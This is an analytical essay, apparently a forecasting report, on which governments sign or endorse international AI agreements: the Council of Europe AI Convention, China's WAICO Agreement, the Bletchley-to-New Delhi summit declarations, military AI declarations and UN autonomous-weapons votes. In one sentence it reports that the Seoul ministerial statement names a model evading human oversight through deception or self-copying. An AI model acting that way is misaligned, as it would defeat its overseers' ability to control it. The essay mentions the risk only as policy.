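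China's foreign ministry did not say in its July and November 2026 announcements how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that preparations were continuing ahead of full operations. Forecasting when the agreement will enter into force therefore requires checking its final clauses.

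China's approval is weak evidence about the other signatories. China proposed and hosts the organisation, and its legislature's Standing Committee seldom faces the shortage of time that delays treaties in the US Senate. Xinhua reported that the session that approved the agreement also adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, revised the Water Law and amended 15 other laws.

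### Who signed in Shanghai

Twenty-nine states signed on 16 July 2026. Eight more followed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, but the report by Cao and Sun does not name the latest one. Signing has slowed from 37 states in about two weeks to one in the next three months.

The July ceremony coincided with a large AI conference attended by official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Twenty-nine out of 102 is 28%, but the rate among the states present must have been somewhat higher, because some of the 102 were organisations that presumably could not sign. WAICO is open to any state, so its 38 founding members can also be compared with the 193 members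 of the UN, which gives about 20%.

SESEC's list of 37 members has 16 from Asia, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. The Asian count includes Russia, which AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists separately from the 12 Asian states it counts at the ceremony. A Chinese research centre that SESEC cites estimates that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's population. That seems high, since the share is about 40% on current population figures. China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population.

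### Why the lists barely overlap

Of the 37 states on the WAICO list, only Georgia and Serbia could have signed the AI Convention. None of the eleven non-members of the Council of Europe that negotiated the convention has joined WAICO. The other 35 states on the list took no part in the negotiations and had no right to sign afterwards, so their absence from the convention is not evidence of what they think of it.

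The reverse comparison is more informative, because the convention's signatories are all free to join WAICO.

| Group | States | On the WAICO list of 37 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| Other states that could sign the AI Convention | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| All other UN members | 137 | 35 | 26% |

States with access to the European treaty have mostly stayed out of the Chinese one. The table can't show whether that access is the reason, because these states are also richer on average, closer to the United States and in less need of training.

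Within the middle group, signing one treaty barely predicts signing the other. Of those 30 states, 20 signed the AI Convention, and one of them, Georgia, also joined WAICO. Of the ten that did not sign the convention, only Serbia joined WAICO. The other nine have signed neither: Argentina, Australia, Azerbaijan, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico, Monaco, Peru and Türkiye. If the two treaties were competing for members, one would expect some of the states that did not sign the convention to join WAICO, but so far only Serbia has.

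Georgia signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and its ambassador in Beijing signed the WAICO Agreement on 31 July 2026. Relations with the EU worsened in between, as the Georgian government suspended its push for accession talks in November 2024. The second signature is weak evidence that Georgia changed sides, because it had already agreed a strategic partnership with China in 2023 and has not renounced its signature of the convention. Neither text forbids signing the other, so a government that wants good relations with both sponsors can sign both.

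### The sponsor

Alignment with China is the best single predictor of who joined WAICO. Nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia, joined. Of the 127 other UN members that belong to neither the EU nor the group eligible for the AI Convention, 26 joined, or about 20%. The one Shanghai member that did not join is India, which is China's rival in a long border dispute and hosted its own AI summit in February 2026. Seven of the ten members of BRICS, a looser group of large emerging economies, also joined, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not.

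The sponsor explains less about the other 28 of the 37 signatories, which are outside the Shanghai grouping. They include Vietnam, which disputes islands with China, and Kenya, which the United States designated a major non-NATO ally in 2024. Most states on good terms with China have not signed.

Council of Europe members signed the AI Convention more often than non-members (79% against 45%) because the Council sponsored it. Alignment with the United States does not reliably predict which non-members signed. Canada, Japan and Israel signed, but Australia, an equally close ally, has not. The EU ratified the convention after the United States had lost interest in it.

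Sponsors also decide who can join. In the convention's preamble, the Council of Europe's members and the other signatories recognise the value of extending cooperation to states that "share the same values", and once the convention enters into force, every existing party will be able to veto newcomers. WAICO's founders opened membership to any state. The entry rules therefore explain some of the apparent alignment between members and sponsors.

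### How much each treaty asks

If depth drives joining, the less demanding treaty, the WAICO Agreement, should attract more states. It had more signatories on its first day, with 29 states compared with nine for the convention. But 67% of the states eligible for the convention have signed it, while about 20% of those eligible for WAICO have joined. Neither comparison is fair, because the convention's eligible states are mostly governments that spent years negotiating it, while WAICO's include dozens that may never have considered joining.

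Existing law should also affect who joins, because it determines how much a state would have to change. Candidates for EU membership have to adopt EU law anyway, including the AI Act, so the convention should require few further changes from them. But seven of the nine candidates in the Council of Europe have signed, compared with eight of the ten other members outside the EU, which is nearly the same rate. Signing may be too easy a step to reflect how hard it would be to comply.

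Ratifications should be more informative, but the evidence from the first two is mixed. The EU already had its AI Act and said it would apply the convention through it, as the explanation predicts. Bosnia and Herzegovina has no comparable law, yet it ratified before Norway, which is adopting the AI Act.

States that join WAICO are not necessarily avoiding regulation. Kenya and Brazil both signed the WAICO Agreement on the first day. Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, and found that Kenya was drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in their sample and that Brazil was legislating ahead of several G7 members. Both countries might be natural members of the convention too, if they were allowed to join it.

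### Region, regime type and capacity

The AI Convention's signatories are concentrated in Europe, and WAICO's in Asia and Africa. Region is a weak explanation by itself because it mostly reflects who took part in the drafting. Schwab and colleagues point out that no African state negotiated the convention, and neither did any state from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council of Europe's AI committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. Cameroon has since signed the WAICO Agreement, but Ghana has not.

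Such exclusion may be a reason to join an alternative. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western-led frameworks often sideline the priorities of countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. China uses the same argument to recruit members. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's Economic Daily, presents the under-representation of developing countries as the background to WAICO. But the grievance is nearly universal in these regions, and most governments there have not signed, including all but 13 of Africa's 55 states.

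Regime type predicts membership better at the extremes. China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and Cuba are in WAICO and not in the convention, although Russia, Iran, Belarus and Cuba had no right to sign the convention, so their absence from it is not evidence about the effect of regime type. Azerbaijan and Türkiye are two of the four eligible European states that have not signed the convention. Regime type fails to predict other cases. Brazil, South Africa and Dominica all have competitive elections but joined WAICO, and Australia and Costa Rica, two of the firmest democracies among the eligible states, have stayed out of the convention.

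African states allow a rough test of whether government capacity affects joining. Okolo and Raji list 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Six of them (Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Senegal and Zambia), or 46%, joined WAICO, compared with seven of the other 42 African states, or 17%. If having a strategy made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The result fits the idea that a government needs officials working on AI before it signs AI agreements. It would also appear if governments that care about AI both write strategies and join organisations, whatever the size of their ministries.

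Three of the Council of Europe's four least populous members, Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, have signed the convention, while Monaco has not. This is close to the 79% rate for all members outside the EU. Small size evidently does not prevent a state from signing when the depositary is an organisation where it already has a permanent delegation.

### Promised benefits

The convention offers no money or training, whereas WAICO's first priority is helping developing countries. In the environmental treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied, such assistance was associated with far more ratifications than any other feature, so a forecaster relying on that result would have expected poorer states to favour WAICO. Most of its members are indeed low- or middle-income countries. Russia, Oman and Brunei are not obvious candidates for aid, and may have joined to sell technology or to please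 China.

The help offered so far looks modest. Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Shared equally among the other 37 founding members, that would be about 27 places a year each. More importantly, Xi made the pledge to developing countries in general, so the places are no reason to join if a government can get them without joining. Governments may still expect members to be served first, or investment and equipment to follow. If WAICO published its spending by country, the figures would show whether they were right.

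### Why two treaties cannot settle it

The AI Convention requires changes in domestic law, has a European sponsor, restricts who can sign and offers no aid, while the WAICO Agreement imposes few obligations, has a Chinese sponsor, is open to all and promises aid. Because the treaties differ in all four ways, any difference in membership could come from any one of them. More signatories would not help separate these effects, because there would still be only two treaties. The treaties also opened at different times, the convention in the last months of the Biden administration and the WAICO Agreement after the United States had turned away from most new international commitments on AI.

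Comparing states instead of treaties helps only a little. The 30 states that were free to choose between the two would be the best evidence, but only two of them have joined WAICO. Membership of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation predicts WAICO signatures well, but that organisation's members are also neighbours, mostly autocracies and mostly poorer than the EU, and none of them could sign the convention.

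Better evidence may come once the convention enters into force and the Committee of Ministers can invite new states. Kenya and Brazil would be the most useful cases. If depth and domestic law matter most, both would probably be interested in the convention, since they are already drafting similar rules. If the sponsor matters most, they would probably stay with WAICO. If eligibility was the main obstacle, several WAICO members would probably accede within a few years. Forecasters would still have to check which states had been invited.

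## Who endorsed the AI summit declarations

The AI Convention and the WAICO Agreement differ in too many ways to show which difference matters to governments. The AI summit declarations allow a better comparison because they come from one series of meetings and are all easy for a government to endorse. If governments join agreements because joining is easy, nearly every government that attends a summit should endorse its text, whatever the wording.

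Most governments behaved that way, but some of the most important did not. China endorsed at Bletchley in 2023, did not endorse at Seoul in 2024, and endorsed again in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul, refused in Paris, and endorsed in New Delhi.

### Four texts

The Bletchley Declaration focused on the dangers of AI. Governments affirmed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to study the risks together, though each country's approach could differ according to its circumstances and laws. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduces its list of 28 countries and the EU with the words "The countries represented were", so attending amounted to endorsing. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

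At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten states and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a separate statement the next day. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* compares the Seoul Declaration's 11 signatories with the 61 in Paris, which makes the growth look larger than it was. The ministers' list is the fairer one to compare with the other summits.

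The ministers were also more specific than the governments at Bletchley had been. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised a role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of risky models developed on their territory. They named two kinds of severe risk, that a model could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and that a model could evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to define thresholds for such risks, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit.

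The focus changed at the Paris summit, which the French government wanted to be about adoption and investment. According to CSIS, the summit's short final statement covered access to AI, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. Signatories agreed to a platform for public interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* quotes passages on human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity.

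The New Delhi declaration is the most cautious of the four. The text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade contains the word "voluntary" ten times. Governments "take note" of most of the new initiatives instead of committing to them. The words "risk", "safety", "human rights", "inclusive" and "diversity" do not appear.

### The same 28 states each time

The number of endorsing countries, excluding the EU and other organisations, rose from 28 at Bletchley to 87 on the Belgrade embassy's New Delhi list, but the guest lists grew too. CSIS reports that Britain capped its summit at 100 people representing about 30 countries, while France had more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. Tracking only the 28 Bletchley states removes most of the effect of the longer guest lists. The Paris entries below come from the list the French presidency published at the close of the summit.

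| Summit | Endorsed, of the 28 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 (100%) | None |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 25 (89%) | Brazil, China, Ireland |
| Paris, 2025 | 22 (79%) | Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 26 (93%) | Nigeria, Türkiye |

Seoul's text was the most precise, yet it lost three governments while the much vaguer Paris statement lost six. New Delhi's high rate fits the idea that softer texts attract more states, but the Paris result suggests that governments care about a declaration's subject at least as much as its precision.

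Eighteen of the 28 endorsed all four texts, and New Zealand brings the total to 19. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part continuously in the main international efforts on AI. The summit lists are consistent with this, although most states could not have taken part from the start because Britain did not invite them.

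Absence at one summit poorly predicted absence at the next. Nine of the 28 states were missing at Seoul or Paris, and all of them except Türkiye endorsed at the following summit.

### China's absence at Seoul

Chinese officials took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names 19 governments as the meeting's main participants, and all of them except China adopted the statement. The Independent also reported that China joined the talks but did not sign. Neither source gives China's reason for not signing, so the coding scheme used for the other lists counts China as absent rather than as having refused.

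There are two plausible explanations for why China did not endorse the Seoul ministerial statement, though both are guesses. China may have objected to the text, which backed outside evaluation of national models and cooperation between AI safety institutes, most of which were in the United States and allied countries. It may also have objected to the format. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting. The ministers' statement opens by building on the leaders' discussions from the day before, so China would have been endorsing a follow-up to talks it had not attended. Exclusion can't be the full explanation, because Britain had also kept China out of the leaders' meeting at Bletchley, and China endorsed that summit's declaration.

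In Paris, the Chinese government explained its position in general terms. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China was willing to work with others on security and share its achievements to build "a community with a shared future for mankind" (RTHK, 2025). This is a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy and would fit almost any text. A comparison with Seoul is more useful. The Paris statement had no thresholds and no evaluations of Chinese models, and the New Delhi declaration, which China also endorsed, includes a clause on respecting national sovereignty.

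### Why the United States refused and then endorsed

The US government gave no official reasons for refusing to endorse the Paris summit statement, as Law Gazette noted at the time. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and he criticised European rules and cooperation with authoritarian governments. According to CSIS, the US delegation reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

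RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites a *Times* report that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI, or the United Nations. If the report was right, the French hosts did not meet all of these demands.

The New Delhi declaration comes close to meeting that list. It mentions neither existential risk nor the United Nations, and its only environmental content is a passage on energy efficiency and AI's demands for energy and natural resources. Governments also recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk describes as in line with the Trump administration's positions. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, used the summit to argue for sector-by-sector regulation and recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move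 the conversation from safety to opportunity.

A change of government can't explain the endorsement, because the same administration was in office in February 2025 and February 2026. The change in wording is a possible explanation, though relations with India or a wish not to leave the summit to China might also have played a part. Of the choices examined here, this one shows the closest match between a difference in wording and a difference in behaviour.

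### Why the United Kingdom did the same

A British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the Paris statement but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain therefore objected that the text was too weak, whereas the United States reportedly objected that it contained too much. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025)).

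Outsiders had trouble matching this explanation to the text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. In April 2025 Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words ministers had wanted removed, and Lord Vallance offered to write with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the February explanation almost word for word in a letter to a different peer that July, without identifying any passage.

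Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration under the same governing party that had refused to endorse the Paris statement, which makes its stated reasons for the refusal harder to believe. The New Delhi declaration has no more on global governance than the Paris statement, and its passage on security is about the security of AI systems and does not mention national security. The same reasons should therefore have led Britain to refuse again.

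Britain may instead have declined to sign because the new US administration had refused to. Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data raised that possibility at the time, in Computer Weekly's report. Britain and the US made the same choice at all four summits, but at three of them both endorsed the declaration, as most states did, so only Paris is informative. There is also some evidence against this explanation. Twycross points out that Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and on sustainability, a subject that Washington reportedly wanted left out.

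Of the 28 Bletchley states, twelve are allied with the United States through NATO or through defence treaties in Asia and the Pacific. Nine of the twelve endorsed in Paris, including Japan, Australia and Canada, although the United States did not. Alignment with Washington may explain why Britain did not endorse, but it did not lead most other allies to do the same.

### Which rule would have predicted best

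A forecaster can test these explanations by turning each into a mechanical rule and counting how often it would have been right. The next table covers ten states, including the major AI powers, the three governments just discussed, and some states whose absences nobody has explained.

| State | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Refused | Endorsed |
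| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Endorsed | Refused | Endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Absent | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| India | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| France | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Germany | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Japan | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Brazil | Endorsed | Absent | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Nigeria | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Absent |
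| Türkiye | Endorsed | Endorsed | Absent | Absent |

Each rule makes ten predictions for each of the last three summits, 30 in all, and counts both "refused" and "absent" as failures to endorse. The first rule uses no information about the state and relies only on the explanation that endorsing demands little of a state.

| Rule | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi | Correct, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
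| Every state endorses | 8 | 7 | 8 | 23 (77%) |
| Every state endorses unless its government has already objected in public to something the text contains or lacks | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 (77%) |
| Same as last time, but reversed if a different party has taken power | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 (70%) |
| Same as last time | 8 | 5 | 7 | 20 (67%) |
| Only states aligned with the host endorse | 8 | 2 | 7 | 17 (57%) |

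Any definition of alignment is rough. For the Seoul summit, a state counts here as aligned with the hosts, South Korea and Britain, if it belongs to NATO or has a bilateral defence treaty with the United States. For Paris, the test is membership of the EU or NATO. India has no comparable defence alliance, so for New Delhi the test is membership of BRICS or of the Quad, India's grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. The alignment rule fails badly for Paris, where two of France's closest allies refused to endorse the declaration, while China, India, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria, none of them in the EU or NATO, endorsed it. A looser rule, in which only the host's rivals stay away, would have been wrong about China at New Delhi.

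The change-of-government rule correctly predicts that Britain and the United States would refuse to endorse in Paris, since Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. It fails for both states a year later in New Delhi, where they endorsed without another change of government. It also wrongly predicts that Germany would drop out in New Delhi, after Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats took the chancellorship in May 2025. A new government is a reason to recheck a state's position, but forecasters can't infer from it which way the position will move.

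A rule that takes the declaration's text into account gains one correct answer and loses another. By February 2025 the Trump administration had already moved against diversity programmes and begun to leave the Paris climate agreement, so anyone who saw a draft could have expected American objections. But the rule would have wrongly predicted a British refusal in New Delhi, based on Britain's complaints about the Paris text. Counting Britain's Paris refusal as a success would raise the rule's score to 24, but a forecaster could not have used Britain's objections because the government explained them only when it refused.

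Predicting that each state will do the same as at the previous summit works poorly here because it treats a single absence as a settled position, though it is a sensible default for many political forecasts. The ten states in the table exaggerate the problem somewhat, since several are there because they switched. Across all 28 Bletchley states and the three later summits, this method is right in 66 of 84 cases (79%), while predicting that every state endorses is right in 73 (87%).

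None of these gaps is strong evidence that one rule is better than another. The past-behaviour and universal-endorsement rules differ on only five of the 30 predictions, and universal endorsement is correct on four of them. If the rules were equally good, universal endorsement would do at least this well on those five about 19% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the decisions aren't independent. France and Germany move together, and perhaps the United States and Britain do too. There have been only four summits, each with a different host and subject, so another like Paris could change the rules' ranking.

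For the next summit, then, a forecaster could reasonably start with a high probability for any regular participant and lower it only on evidence about that government and that text. The evidence to look for is the draft. EU governments settled their position on the Paris statement in a written vote that ended on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, with all delegations in favour (the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025)). Officials therefore had the text days in advance, and RUSI describes a leaked version as the talk of the first morning in Paris.

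### Smaller groups with a clear sponsor

Geopolitical alignment may matter more in groups built around one power than at summits that invite everyone. The Pax Silica declaration is a recent example. It is a non-binding American initiative on AI supply chains, including chips, minerals and energy. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore were among the countries that signed in December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India signed in February, during the AI summit it hosted.

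The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* compares the signatories by their defence and trade ties to the United States. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain have defence treaties with Washington. Singapore, India and the Gulf states do not, so a forecast based only on military alliances would have missed them, but they can contribute engineers, capital, energy or chip manufacturing to an AI supply chain.

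Members of the group have still endorsed texts alongside China. Eight of the nine signatories named above also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and six of them had endorsed the Paris one. India joined the group, which is partly meant to reduce dependence on China, and signed a general declaration with China in the same week.

Membership in a group of friends at the United Nations is a weaker test of which side a state is on. These groups are informal circles of diplomatic missions that support a cause. The United States and Morocco have led one on AI for sustainable development, and China and Zambia lead another on building AI capacity in developing countries. A mission can belong to both, and in 2024 the United States and China each backed the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. Membership is weak evidence of alignment where joining one side's group does not harm relations with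 the other. Zambia's co-leadership with China is stronger evidence, since leading a group takes work, and Zambia later signed the WAICO Agreement.

### Does a long list only mean an empty text?

Critics of the Paris summit thought governments had signed its declaration because it committed them to almost nothing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make the same argument about shallow treaties. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called the text extremely vague and urged countries not to endorse it. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the leaked draft "vague, fluffy". Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that the money and institutions announced in Paris mattered far more than the communiqué.

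The New Delhi declaration supports this objection. It has the most endorsers and the fewest commitments of the summit declarations, and Iran, Russia, China and the United States could all accept it. A forecaster can therefore infer almost nothing from a state's endorsement about what that state would accept in a treaty.

The refusals, however, are evidence that the declarations matter. The United States set conditions on the wording, and Britain put up with months of questions in Parliament rather than endorse a declaration it said it mostly agreed with. EU governments held a formal vote on a text that bound none of them. Officials evidently expect someone to quote these statements back at them.

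This reply is right about some governments, but there is too little evidence to extend it to the others. In 11 of the 84 decisions that the 28 Bletchley states made after the first summit, the state did not endorse. Only two of these, by the United States and the United Kingdom in Paris, are documented refusals by a named government. RUSI reports that other Bletchley participants also refused in Paris, but does not name them. The other nine may have been refusals, or they may have had ordinary causes such as a minister's full schedule.

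A state can also refuse a text that would not have constrained anyone. In the simple model of joining, the burden of compliance, the loss of sovereignty and the gain from other states' cooperation are all close to zero for a declaration like the one in Paris. The decision then depends on the reward for joining, which can be negative. Endorsing language on diversity three weeks after taking office on a promise to end diversity programmes would have embarrassed the Trump administration at home, whatever the statement required. Refusing also rewarded the administration with news coverage.

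A declaration's wording can make it politically difficult for a state to endorse even when complying would be easy, and these two kinds of difficulty lead to different forecasts. The difficulty of complying depends on a state's laws and industry, which change slowly. Political objections to endorsing depend on which words are charged in that country that year, and a host can remove those objections by deleting a few words.

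## Military AI: who backs a treaty and who prefers voluntary rules

Military AI allows a better controlled comparison of support for treaties and voluntary rules than the four AI summit declarations, which were all voluntary. Since 2023, the same governments have had to decide both whether to endorse voluntary principles for military use of AI and whether to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

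If sovereignty costs drive the choice, the states with the most to lose should accept the voluntary principles and resist the treaty. The United States did this until 2024, but few other states have. Most of the governments that oppose or abstain in UN votes on autonomous weapons have not endorsed the latest voluntary text, while several of the treaty's strongest supporters have.

The voluntary texts cover every military use of AI, from logistics to targeting, while the proposed treaty would cover one kind of weapon. No treaty text exists yet, so a government's position on it consists of speeches and votes and is easy to change.

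### The American declaration

The United States unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and began to put it into practice that November. Under its ten measures, endorsing states should be able to audit their military AI systems, define each system's purpose, test it throughout its life, and have senior officials review the uses with the gravest consequences, according to a summary from Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base. The declaration has no legal force, but *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a Lieber Institute commentary, notes that endorsing states still have to get their armed forces to adopt the principles.

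The United States and 45 other states endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at its launch in November 2023, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). Many were American allies and partners, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China did not endorse it, as Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*. The total was 47 by the end of that month, 51 in January 2024 (DefenseScoop, *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration*, 2024) and 58 by the end of 2024. Eight of the twelve states that joined after launch day did so in the first four months.

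In March 2024 the State Department hosted the first meeting of the endorsing states, with participants from 60 countries. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 states had endorsed by then and names Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs of three working groups. Austria is also a leading advocate of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so its government evidently doesn't regard voluntary rules and a treaty as alternatives.

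### Three summits on responsible military AI

The REAIM summits began as a project of the Netherlands and South Korea. Each has ended with a non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
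| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

These totals and the two powers' positions come mostly from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school. News reports from 2026 are less reliable on China. A Reuters story, which Dawn printed as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), says about 60 nations "excluding China" endorsed a blueprint at the two earlier summits. This treats two texts as one, and China did endorse the 2023 text, as Reuters reported at the time. Anyone coding China's record from the 2026 story would miss that its position had changed.

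The share of participants that endorsed also fell, from about two thirds of the more than 90 governments represented in Seoul to 41% in A Coruña (35 of 85). The list then grew, as it had after New Delhi. RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks after the summit, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. That would be 53% of participants if all the late endorsers had attended.

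### Why only 35 endorsed in A Coruña

Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of that relationship, had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, also told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

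The texts partly support Afina's explanation, which is about depth. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) describes the endorsers of the first text as underlining the need to put responsible use of AI higher on the political agenda, which no government would find hard. The REAIM (2026) text goes into much more detail about running an army, inviting states to carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, certify systems for defined uses, and train operators before they use a system in the field.

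The 2026 text only asks states to "consider" risk assessments, "encourage" the appointment of a responsible official, and exchange information where this is consistent with national security. It also leaves out the 2024 blueprint's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. If such conditions had been the main obstacle to endorsement, dropping them should have attracted more endorsers.

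Depth explains the American decision even less well. The declaration that Washington asked other governments to endorse in 2023 and 2024 already included testing, defined uses and senior oversight. Since then the demands on the US military had changed little, but a new administration had taken office.

The transatlantic explanation is also weak, because 24 of the 31 other NATO members are on the list. Washington's closest allies should have stayed off it if governments were afraid of annoying the United States. All twelve Bletchley states that have a defence alliance with the United States are on it too, three more than endorsed in Paris. The seven missing NATO members are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. The first four border Russia or its ally Belarus and had recently decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so they may have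 been unwilling to accept any restrictions on their armies. This can't fully explain their absence, because Finland was also leaving the mine treaty and still endorsed.

RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025 and that it lost momentum because of the delay. It rejects the idea that governments had turned to a rival UN process, because the Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which they want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries won't accept any. His own government endorsed the text, so the dilemma evidently does not prevent every state from doing so.

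None of these accounts comes from a government explaining why it refused. Most of the missing states are best coded as absent, and their reasons have to be inferred.

### Votes on autonomous weapons at the UN

The General Assembly has voted on an autonomous weapons resolution every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

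| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | |

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published the committee results for 2024 (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*), 2025 (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The full Assembly's results are in Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

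Most of the change in the number of yes votes comes from which states were present to vote. In 2024, for example, the total rose from 161 to 166 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted yes in the full Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. As a share of the votes cast, support was between 90% and 93% in all six votes from 2023 to 2025, so neither the fall from 161 to 156 nor the rise to 163 should be treated as a change in support.

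Russia and Belarus voted against the resolution in 2023, 2024 and 2025. North Korea abstained in 2023 and has voted no since. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained every time, and Israel abstained twice before voting no in 2025. The United States made the biggest change, voting yes in 2023 and 2024 under Joe Biden and no in 2025 under Donald Trump. India moved the other way, from a no in 2023 to an abstention in 2024, and in 2025 it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

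Using the UN catalogue's sponsorship lists to code support can mislead. The entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Russia, China and Nicaragua among the resolution's additional sponsors, but Russia voted against it and the other two abstained. The note probably belongs to a different text.

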